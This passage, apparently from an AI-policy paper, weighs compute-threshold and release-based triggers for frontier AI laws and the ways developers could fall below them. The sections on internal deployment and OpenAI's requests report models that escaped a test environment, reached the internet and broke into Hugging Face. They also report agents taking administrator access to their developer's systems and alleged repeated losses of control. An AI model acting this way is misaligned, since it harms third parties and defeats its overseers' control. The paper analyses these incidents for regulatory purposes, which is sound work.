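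The EU's count is broader and covers compute from all "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of *synthetic data*, which is text that a model generates for use in training. Synthetic data can determine whether the distilled model crosses the EU threshold. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, because the model's weights are not being adjusted. If the 300-billion-parameter model generated all 20 trillion tokens, that took 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which brings the small model's total to 1.56 × 10^25, above the threshold. If it generated only a quarter of the tokens, the total is 6.6 × 10^24, below the threshold. It is less clear what a company should count when another company's model generated the text.

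SB 53 counts the compute used in later training as well as the original run, but it does not mention synthetic data. Even if the compute used to generate that data were counted, this distilled model would still be far below 10^26 operations.

Reinforcement learning raises another counting problem because the model uses compute both to write out attempts at a task and to learn from them. Suppose the large model learns from 20 trillion tokens of its own attempts. If the developer counts only the compute used for learning, the total is 9.0 × 10^25 operations. Including the compute used to write the attempts raises it to 1.02 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. SB 53 is most naturally read to include both, but a developer this close to the threshold would have a reason to argue otherwise.

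Developers also abandon some training runs. If this company had twice stopped pretraining halfway and started again from scratch, the abandoned runs would have used another 5.4 × 10^25 operations. The usual convention excludes this compute, which seems right because it contributed nothing to the released model. But under the EU's wording, someone could argue that the company "intended" the abandoned runs to improve the model.

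| What the count includes | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model: final pretraining run only | 5.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Large model: pretraining and learning from its own attempts | 9.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Large model: the same, plus writing the attempts | 1.02 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Large model: pretraining plus two runs abandoned halfway | 1.08 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
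| Distilled model: its own training only | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Distilled model: the same, plus writing all its training text | 1.56 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 300-billion-parameter model, a third is 1.8 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore use 1.7 × 10^25 operations to modify that model without becoming a provider, even though a new model trained with the same compute would be above the EU threshold.

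In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend a lower threshold, with the United States counting any fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They base this on their finding that fine-tuning raises a language model's general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of that compute. They acknowledge that estimates like these come from experiments designed for other purposes, so the exact percentage should not carry much weight. SB 1047, California's vetoed predecessor to SB 53, used a fixed amount instead. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

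### Getting the capability without the compute

Even a perfect count of training operations measures a model's capability only indirectly. Legislators use it because models trained with more compute generally make fewer errors and can do more, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations.

Better algorithms have the broadest effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, so that even models that had never taken the same test could be compared. It then used data on training compute to separate progress due to larger training runs from progress due to better methods, and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Earlier research on language models, which the law review article cites, found slower progress, equivalent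 to doubling compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year.

The table shows what happens to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | Time until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | About 15 months |
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | About 30 months |

At the faster rate, a developer that stays just below the fixed legal threshold of 10^26 operations could, after two years, train an unregulated model that would have needed 36 times as much compute (3.6 × 10^27 operations) at the start.

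The sixfold figure is an average, and a single capability score doesn't show differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a test involving images. A regulator worried about help with biological weapons cannot assume that the compute needed for that skill falls at the average rate.

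Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can greatly improve particular skills with little compute. Pistillo and Villalobos show results for three families of models whose fine-tuning took less than a tenth of the original compute. One of them, Minerva, became much better at mathematics after extra training on mathematical text. Under the American laws, these operations count toward a model's total, but adding 10% rarely takes the total over a threshold, even if the extra training has produced the one ability the law is meant to address.

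Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and other forms of model reuse can cut the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. They estimate that *model expansion*, which means enlarging a trained model and continuing to train it, saves between 20% and 76%. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch might then take between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25, a range entirely below the American threshold.

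A developer can also have a finished model use more computation on each request, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation at this stage usually replaces about a hundredfold increase in training compute. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that would need 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass may need only 10^24 if the model can sample repeatedly. None of the thresholds that Ansari reviewed count the computation used to answer requests. The developer pays for the extra computation on every request, which discourages this approach for a product with hundreds of millions of users, but much less for a company that wants a few hundred very good answers for its own research.

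Pistillo and Villalobos propose adjusting the count for these savings. With a tenfold adjustment for distillation, the small model's 3.6 × 10^24 operations would count as 3.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold but still below the American one. The adjusted count would track capability more closely, but it would lose much of the appeal of a compute threshold, which is that it avoids arguments over such details. The regulator would have to know which methods a developer used and agree on a factor for each, and the best factors would change as the methods improved.

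### New York's distillation clause

New York tried a simpler approach. As first enacted, the RAISE Act covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, regardless of the smaller model's own compute. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also gives the $5 million figure.

The 30-billion-parameter model shows roughly how much that clause would have covered. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training the small model would take 2.5 million chip-hours and cost about $5 million, almost exactly the clause's threshold. If rental prices fell by a fifth, the same training would cost $4 million and fall below it. The clause would not have applied to this model at either price, because the larger model it was derived from used less than 10^26 operations and so was not a frontier model.

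Since the March 2026 amendment removed the clause on distilled models, a distilled model has no release duties in New York unless its own training passes 10^26 operations. There is a reasonable case for the change. The developer of the larger model already has duties, a distilled model is usually somewhat weaker than its source, and distillation is hard to define now that ordinary web text contains so much writing by AI. But those duties fall on whoever trained the larger model, and someone else may do the distilling. Distillation can also change a model's behaviour, so a safety report on the larger model doesn't fully describe the smaller one.

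California's legislators knew that SB 53's compute threshold would exclude some foundation models. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the threshold among the changes to the bill. In the Act's findings, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, the legislature accepts that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

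### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than the American threshold of 10^26 operations, and many used considerably less, according to Kaplan (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the figures on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post mainly about using pretraining loss to pace AI development. Sam McCandlish, also of Anthropic, clarified on social media that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong.

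Observers had expected the leading models to be well past that point by now. At the end of 2024, a database kept by the research group Epoch AI listed around 20 models above 10^25 operations and none above 10^26, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. The compute behind notable models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. If that growth had continued, the largest runs would have been 16 to 25 times bigger by the end of 2026, and a typical frontier model would have been well above the American threshold.

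The disclosure doesn't show that every leading model is below the 10^26 threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" could exclude Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, which may have used more. Kaplan's figures also cover only one company. Even so, a model below the threshold is not a frontier model under SB 53, so Anthropic could have released most of this year's Claude models without the public report that the statute requires. Anthropic has long published reports on its models voluntarily, so the public may have lost little in this case, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could have published nothing.

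Anthropic had no shortage of chips. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. At the rental price used above, $10 billion would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 operations. Much of the money presumably goes to serving customers and running experiments, but the comparison shows that a company's total compute is a poor guide to the size of any one run.

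The disclosure also suggests that the sixfold estimate may be too low. Kaplan writes that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outsiders also overestimated compute for the earlier models that Ho and colleagues studied, they attributed too much progress to larger runs and too little to better methods, and efficiency has been improving more than sixfold a year.

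### Efficient by accident or on purpose

Here, a model that falls below a threshold counts as avoidance only if its developer chose the training method to escape the law, not if the developer simply found a better method. There is very little evidence of such avoidance. Pistillo and Villalobos explain how a developer could use each technique to get round a threshold, and they quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who argued that the EU threshold gives companies an incentive to optimise models to fall under it. These are arguments about opportunity and motive, and there is no well-documented case of a developer changing its training to stay below 10^25 or 10^26.

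Such a case would be hard to recognise. A smaller model is cheaper to train and run, so a company that gave no thought to the law would adopt most of the same methods. Tax planning was usually easier to recognise, since nobody buys a collar with a carefully chosen $20-to-$25 band without a reason to avoid selling.

Economists who study notches look for *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just below the line. If several companies reported training runs of 9.8 × 10^25 operations, a regulator would have good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's statement that many of its models used "considerably less" than the threshold suggests that they were not bunched below it. But nobody can test for bunching properly with public data, because outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more. Before the disclosure, Nesov had guessed that one generation of Anthropic's Opus models took 3 ×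 10^26 operations, and he has since revised that downwards.

American developers have also had little motive to avoid the threshold so far, because staying below it spares them little more than paperwork. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that include mandatory independent testing through all stages of training, development and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. If California attached duties like these to the present threshold, a developer would have much more to gain from keeping a training run just below it, at 9.8 × 10^25 operations. The lack of avoidance under a disclosure law is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a stricter law.

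The remedy depends on whether a company falls below the compute threshold on purpose. An anti-avoidance rule can deal with a company that splits or disguises its training, but not with one that simply needs less compute than it did last year. Current evidence suggests the second case is the larger problem. Bringing that company's models back under the law would require changing the threshold or adding a second trigger.

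### Why use compute at all

Despite these weaknesses, compute has practical advantages that other measures lack, and the law review article lists several. Training a large model requires compute, and anyone with the records can count it. A developer can estimate the amount in advance, and a regulator can check it afterwards. Because so much compute is expensive, the trigger also excludes universities and small companies without a special exemption. A test of dangerous capabilities has almost none of these properties, because nobody can run it until the model exists, and experts may disagree about the result.

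Compute predicts a model's general accuracy much better than it predicts particular abilities. Early versions of GPT-3, for example, scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, after which scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Whether or not they are right, a regulator could not have predicted the arithmetic score from the compute.

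The article therefore recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, not as a measure of risk. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue much the same in their 2024 paper on training compute thresholds, where they say compute should be used to identify models for further examination but not to decide which safeguards those models need. Ansari is more critical of compute but also keeps it as a first screen. The disagreement is over how far a law can safely rely on that screen alone. California has no equivalent of the European Commission's power to designate a model below the threshold, so a model that the filter misses there gets no further scrutiny.

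### 10^25 or 10^26

At the prices assumed above, reaching the 10^25 threshold costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. Reaching 10^26 costs about $140 million, which only a large company or a very well-backed laboratory could afford. Supporters of the higher threshold argue that a law about catastrophic risk should concentrate on those few companies, and that a lower one would burden smaller competitors whose models are well behind the frontier. Around 20 models exceeded 10^25 operations by the end of 2024, so the EU's threshold already covered more than a handful of leading companies.

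The case for the lower figure has become stronger since then. Anthropic's disclosure shows that a threshold of 10^26 misses models that have advanced the frontier. At the sixfold rate, a developer in December 2026 needs only 1.7 × 10^25 operations to match a model that took 10^26 a year earlier. Someone who favored 10^26 in December 2025 because of what a model trained with that much compute could do should now prefer a threshold much closer to the EU's.

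The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 operations depends at least as much on what the threshold triggers as on AI itself, though both sides tend to treat it as a question about AI. If a developer above the line only has to notify the regulator, covering some harmless models adds little burden, and the EU reduces that burden further by letting the developer rebut the presumption of systemic risk. If the developer needs a licence, each harmless model above the line means months of wasted work. The American laws have no such rebuttal, which is a reason to be cautious about copying the lower number into them. A legislator could use both thresholds, requiring notice at 10^25 and imposing heavier duties at 10^26 or after a failed capability test.

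### Keeping the number up to date

Any fixed compute threshold will need changing, and whether to raise or lower it depends on the law's purpose. If legislators are worried about an absolute level of danger, such as practical help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models need less compute to reach that level. If they want to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise as leading developers use more compute. California defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, by deaths and property damage, which suggests lowering the threshold over time. The EU's test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which could justify either raising or lowering the threshold.

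The EU has the quickest procedure because the Commission can itself change the compute threshold when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

An earlier version of SB 53 would similarly have let California's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. According to the Assembly analysis, legislators replaced that power with a yearly report from the California Department of Technology. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the report to recommend definitions that reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The department must also aim for definitions that are simple to apply. These aims conflict, because a plain compute figure is simple to apply, while keeping up with technological developments favours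 a capability test or a series of adjustments for different training methods.

The procedure is also slow compared with the technology. Suppose the department recommends a lower threshold on January 1, 2027, and the legislature passes it that autumn. It would take effect on January 1, 2028, on the state's ordinary calendar. At the sixfold rate, a threshold that was correct when the department recommended it would be six times too high by the time it took effect. The House bill would do worse in this respect, since the Under Secretary could only raise the threshold.

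A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 instead covered any model that a developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *in 2024*, as measured on common benchmarks. The amount of compute that triggers such a rule falls as algorithms improve, without anyone amending the law. But the developer has to predict the model's performance before training it, benchmarks go out of date as models reach the top scores, and by 2030 people would be arguing about what a 2024 model could do. The legislature replaced this test with a plain compute figure before passing the bill, which Governor Newsom then vetoed. A scale like that of Ho and colleagues, which can link old tests to new ones, would make the idea easier to carry out today, though it would still reduce a model to a single number.

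### How compute does on the four tests

The developer controls this trigger almost completely, because it decides how large a run to start and can stop early if the count gets too close to the threshold. It can also postpone the trigger by training a model to 9.5 × 10^25 operations, using it for six months, and only then adding the reinforcement learning that takes the total over 10^26. California's "intends to use" wording covers a developer that planned the later training from the start, but an enforcer would have to prove the plan. The developer could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it decided on the extra training later.

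Distillation, expansion and computation at use are already good substitutes for training compute, and they are improving. Developers want a capable model and perform training operations only to get one. Compute is therefore a weaker trigger than construction work is for a building permit.

Financial incentives mostly encourage developers to avoid this trigger. Hedging shares in public cost owners about 8% of the stock's value, whereas a developer that switches to a more efficient method saves money. However, someone has to train a large model before anyone can distil it, and that first model may be above the threshold. Inventing a new training method also takes skilled researchers and a great deal of experimental compute. But published methods spread, and a company that builds on other people's research pays for few of those experiments.

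Outsiders cannot see the operation count, as the errors in public estimates of Claude's compute show. An inspector with access to a developer's records could check it fairly well, but would first have to know that a training run took place. This is one argument for registering large computing clusters. Developers that stay below the threshold currently don't have to tell anyone how far below it they were. Requiring a short confidential notice of the operation count and training method at a much lower figure, say 10^24, would be a small burden on companies. A regulator could use these notices to see whether many models fell just under the main threshold, and to propose a new threshold before the old one stopped covering the models it was meant for.

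## Testing a trigger based on release or deployment

A trigger based on release, like a tax on sales, lets the developer choose when it applies and get much of the model's value beforehand. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that by then the model had helped the company's engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible, designed three working electronic devices and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic describes all of this as prerelease testing, and some of it surely was, but a finished migration is useful to Anthropic even if no one else ever uses the model.

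A developer that delays releasing a model gives up sales, but it can still use the model to help build the next one. An investor has no similar advantage, because holding shares doesn't help make more shares. Amodei has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude", and Kwon and Casper cite this remark as a reason to watch internal use.

### How far ahead the unreleased models are

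The charts that Kaplan published in December 2026 include three models that Anthropic had not released. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| Model | Date (2026) | Score | Released by December 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
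| Claude Fable 5 | June | 169.9 | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 | Yes |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 177.4 | Yes |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 | No |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 | Yes |
| Internal model | November | 186.3 | No |

The internal model from September scored higher than the model Anthropic released in November. The newest internal model is 6.9 points ahead of Fable 5.2. The Fable line gained 9.5 points in about five months, so at that pace the lead equals three to four months of progress. Kaplan's caption describes the internal model with the lowest pretraining loss (the November one) as the strongest that Anthropic currently deploys internally.

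None of this explains why Anthropic kept the models back. It may have been finishing their training, testing them or waiting for enough chips to serve customers, and nothing in the charts suggests that it was putting off a legal duty. OpenAI also has an unreleased November model, with a loss of 0.732 on the company's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra (a lower loss means better predictions).

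Developers can also know about a specific dangerous ability before release. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. By September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed that it did. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released Astra in early September. The interval was short and OpenAI had told the public about the ability, but California's report would not have been due until the release.

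### What developers already do before release

OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, it keeps models in contained environments. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models are trained without internet access and that training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its public release.

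When a company reviews a model before giving it to staff, the review creates a date to which a law could attach a duty. This partly answers a common objection to regulating internal use, which is that no clear moment marks its start. Kwon and Casper themselves note that a model may move gradually from experiment to daily reliance without anyone deciding to deploy it. The weakness of this trigger is that the company decides what counts as leaving research.

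Some of OpenAI's own rules take effect even earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 ties most safeguards to deployment, but at the Critical level it requires them during development "irrespective of deployment plans". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would be well before release. But OpenAI describes its guidelines as early ones, and a company can rewrite a voluntary policy more easily than a state can amend a statute.

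### Three gaps in the law

Kwon and Casper compared four texts as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found three gaps. First, it is often unclear whether use by a developer's own staff is enough to bring a model under the law. Second, assessments happen at fixed points, although internal models keep changing. Third, regulators depend on the developer to tell them what it is running.

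| Law or bill | Does staff use bring duties? | When must the developer look again? | What can officials learn about a model that stays inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably, but by an indirect route | When it has reason to think its safety justification no longer holds | A high-level safety framework and serious incidents; the detailed model report comes with market release |
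| California SB 53 | Yes for large developers, but no public report | On a schedule, and when the developer's own criteria are met | Summaries without test data, incident reports, and what protected whistleblowers reveal |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models with a link to New York | As in California | As in California, with a register of developers but no whistleblower protection |
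| AIREA | Yes on paper, but the ban on deployment only affects models that leave the developer's custody | Before release | Code, data and weights, once officials know whom to ask |

Kwon and Casper conclude that the EU AI Act would cover most internal models, though indirectly. The Act's rules for general-purpose *models* apply when a provider places the model on the market, which giving it to staff does not obviously do. Its rules for AI *systems*, however, apply when a provider puts one into service, which includes supplying it "for own use". They connect the two through Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, under which a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. They argue that most internal models would meet this condition, because staff use nearly always means connecting a model to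 tools and company data.

That conclusion may be too confident. The same recital excludes a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could plausibly argue that its researchers' coding assistant fits that description. A regulator could also plausibly answer that the assistant is essential, since the company's product is AI and the assistant writes most of the code for it.

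The Act's research exemptions are narrower than their names suggest. One excludes systems that a developer built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this covers, for example, a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it, but not a commercial model that speeds up work on the next product. Another exemption excludes research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service, but it leaves open when a model has entered service if it does useful work while still being developed.

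### How much use is "extensive"?

The California and New York statutes explicitly cover use by a developer's own staff. They require a large developer to review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively".

Which use of a model counts as more extensive can depend on how use is measured. Suppose 3,000 employees each generate 200,000 tokens a day with a new model, or 600 million in total. Ten researchers run 10,000 automated agents that each generate 50 tokens a second, or about 43 billion a day in total. The employees' use is 300 times more extensive by headcount, but the researchers' use is 72 times more extensive by volume. The researchers' agents are probably the greater worry, because nobody can read that much output.

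Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to set the threshold. A functional test would depend on whether the company relies on the model for consequential work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure, or runs it with reduced safeguards. This is close to what legislators care about, but officials would have to trust the developer's description. A limit on the total computation used to run the model would be easier to check and harder to game, but it would cover some heavy use that is harmless and miss some light use that is dangerous. A sensible draft might use the computation limit as the default and the functional test for models that can change the company's code or start training runs.

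The question still appears to be open. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code, does not define extensive use. For risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight, the framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", but it does not list those cases. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still described basic matters, such as how detailed these frameworks should be, as choices for California to make. In January, Kwon and Casper called the key boundaries in the EU untested.

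### Models that change between assessments

A company might test a model in January, then fine-tune it every day in February and connect it to more tools. By March the model may be much more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. Kwon and Casper find this problem in both the US and Europe, because the developer decides which changes are material. SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it determines that a model is "substantially modified", but lets the developer choose the criteria.

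If a developer treats a 10% gain on some test as material and makes ten changes that each raise the score by 2%, no single change counts as material, but the total gain is almost 22%. The remedy is to compare each version with the last one the developer assessed, not with the one just before it.

Under OpenAI's framework, for models subject to the EU Act, the company will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It may decide not to if capabilities have not materially changed "since the last update", or if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. The second exception saves work on a report that is about to become obsolete, but launches can be delayed. If a developer's next launch is repeatedly delayed, it could go a long time without an update, perhaps in good faith. A drafter could fix this by requiring the update if the new model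 has not been released by the end of the month.

### What only the developer knows

When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and rivals study it, but a model used only inside the company produces no such signals. AIREA would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials cannot send a demand to a company they don't know is covered. Kwon and Casper point out that a company could run a powerful internal system for years undetected unless an employee reported it or the company released it.

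One answer is for AI companies to let outsiders see inside. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the public can't see what happens inside these companies and proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models and monitoring on site.

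Such access depends on terms that the developer accepts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason and arguably a safety reason too, but it means readers have to take METR's word. A regulator with its own right to see the evidence would not have to rely on METR's account.

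California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, says that even subpoenas have not closed this gap. The state sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. It also alleges that OpenAI is developing models "drastically more advanced" than those on the market. The state has yet to prove these claims in court.

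### Disputes over what to call a model

If release is the trigger, developers and regulators can disagree about whether a release has happened and what was released. Words such as "preview", "experimental" and "frontier" have commercial meanings that may differ from their legal ones.

Calling a release a "preview" has no legal effect in California, where whether a report is due depends on the primary purpose of the access. A clearer rule would count any use of the model by outsiders for their own work as deployment, even if they also send back comments.

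A preview need not delay disclosure. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and the full model in July, and it published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and safeguards) for each. The dispute that followed was about what the cards contained. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's framework sets out risk tiers for four dangers, including loss of control, but the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra assigned no tiers. The Midas Project says the law requires companies to follow their published frameworks. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

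OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. In the newer document, OpenAI promises tiers only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, which supports its position. But OpenAI also states there that it currently estimates loss-of-control risk and publishes details of its assessments at launch, and the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk. The Attorney General's November suit may not resolve this, since its cover page cites unfair-competition and nuisance law and not SB 53.

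A model that leads the field might fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model, because the American statutes define the term only by training compute. A developer could therefore advertise a model as its most advanced and correctly maintain that it owes no frontier report. With the confidential notice of training compute suggested earlier, a regulator could check whether the developer owes a report.

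Version names are no better as a guide. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, each 0.1 step brought a gain of nearly five points on Anthropic's index, which is more than the gap between Opus 5.5 and the later Fable 5.2. Anthropic also sells one model under two names. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while Mythos 5.2 is for organisations that apply for access. A rule based on weights would treat them as one model and require one report. But the risk of misuse depends heavily on the safeguards, so a single report is adequate only if it assesses each version separately. An update can also change the risk without changing the weights, by removing a safeguard or adding a powerful tool, and a definition of substantial modification that mentions only retraining would not cover it.

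### Releasing in one place and not another

A developer can also release a model in one country and withhold it in another. The EU's duties for general-purpose models begin when a provider places the model on the EU market, so a company that launches in the United States in March and in Europe in September can sell the model to Americans for six months before those duties begin. Companies have sometimes delayed or withheld models in the EU and the UK, though not necessarily to avoid the law.

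Withholding a model from Europe doesn't protect Europeans from every risk the model creates, since a criminal in another country can use it to attack a European hospital. But withholding it from Europe differs from keeping it inside the company, because researchers elsewhere can test it and European officials can read any report published in California. Europe mainly loses its own power to demand more. The developer loses European sales, so while the duty is light, this is an expensive way to postpone it.

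To stay outside New York's law, a company would have to keep both its product and its engineers' work out of the state. That is harder to do quietly than leaving New York out of a launch, although a company with no office there might already do no engineering work in the state.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the Attorney General's complaint, hundreds of coordinated agents carried out the attack over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face days later. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident, which fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

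On August 21, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that developers have not finished training or testing. The amended law would require developers to monitor these models for signs of a serious incident, which OpenAI would define as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development to stop models from bypassing internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it originally opposed.

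The monitoring duty would not depend on a release date, so developers could not postpone it by delaying a release. But OpenAI's definition of an incident requires harm to a third party's data. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator access to critical systems. A breach like that might not meet the definition, even though a model controlling its developer's systems is an obvious warning sign. California could drop the reference to third parties or treat a breach of the developer's own security as a separate kind of incident.

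### Where a release trigger still works

Release remains a good trigger for risks that come from outsiders. A developer knows its staff and can monitor them, while a public product may have millions of anonymous users, some of whom will try to misuse it. Anthropic's decision to give everyone access to Fable but vet applicants for Mythos reflects that difference. A check before release is even more important when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't take them back. For accidents and loss of control, a trigger at release often comes too late, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

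A release trigger does badly on the first of the four tests, control, because the developer chooses the release date and, within limits, what to call the model.

Whether internal use is a good substitute for release depends on what the developer wants. It can replace much of a model's value for research but almost none of its sales revenue. A company that depends on subscriptions has to release something eventually, but it need not release every model. It could use one model internally for six months to help build a second, then release only the second. The public report would describe only the second model, unless the law also treated long staff use as deployment.

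Developers currently lose a lot of revenue by delaying a release. Suppose a model would earn $10 million a day from customers. A release report that costs $2 million to prepare would equal about five hours of sales, and no company would hold a model back to avoid it. A three-month safety test would cost $900 million in lost sales, but withholding the model to avoid the test would lose the same sales, so the developer still has no reason to withhold it. The developer can, however, keep using the model internally during those three months. A requirement that must be met before release therefore delays only customers' access, and the delay hurts the developer less as internal use becomes more valuable.

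The main strength of a release trigger is that regulators can see when a release happens. They can also learn about earlier internal use by requiring every release report to state when employees began using the model and for what. A developer that reviews its models before internal deployment, as OpenAI now does, should already have the date on file.

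## Choosing between covering models and covering companies

Compute and release triggers both attach to a model, so a developer can avoid them by changing how it trains, names or releases that model. A law can instead attach its duties to the company, an approach lawyers call *entity-based regulation*. American banking law partly works this way. A bank with $250 billion or more in assets faces closer supervision, whatever products it sells.

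### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose using AI developers' spending to decide which ones a law covers. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is an illustration, and they say legislators could count spending on compute alone. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office. He now works at OpenAI, which any such law would cover, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*.

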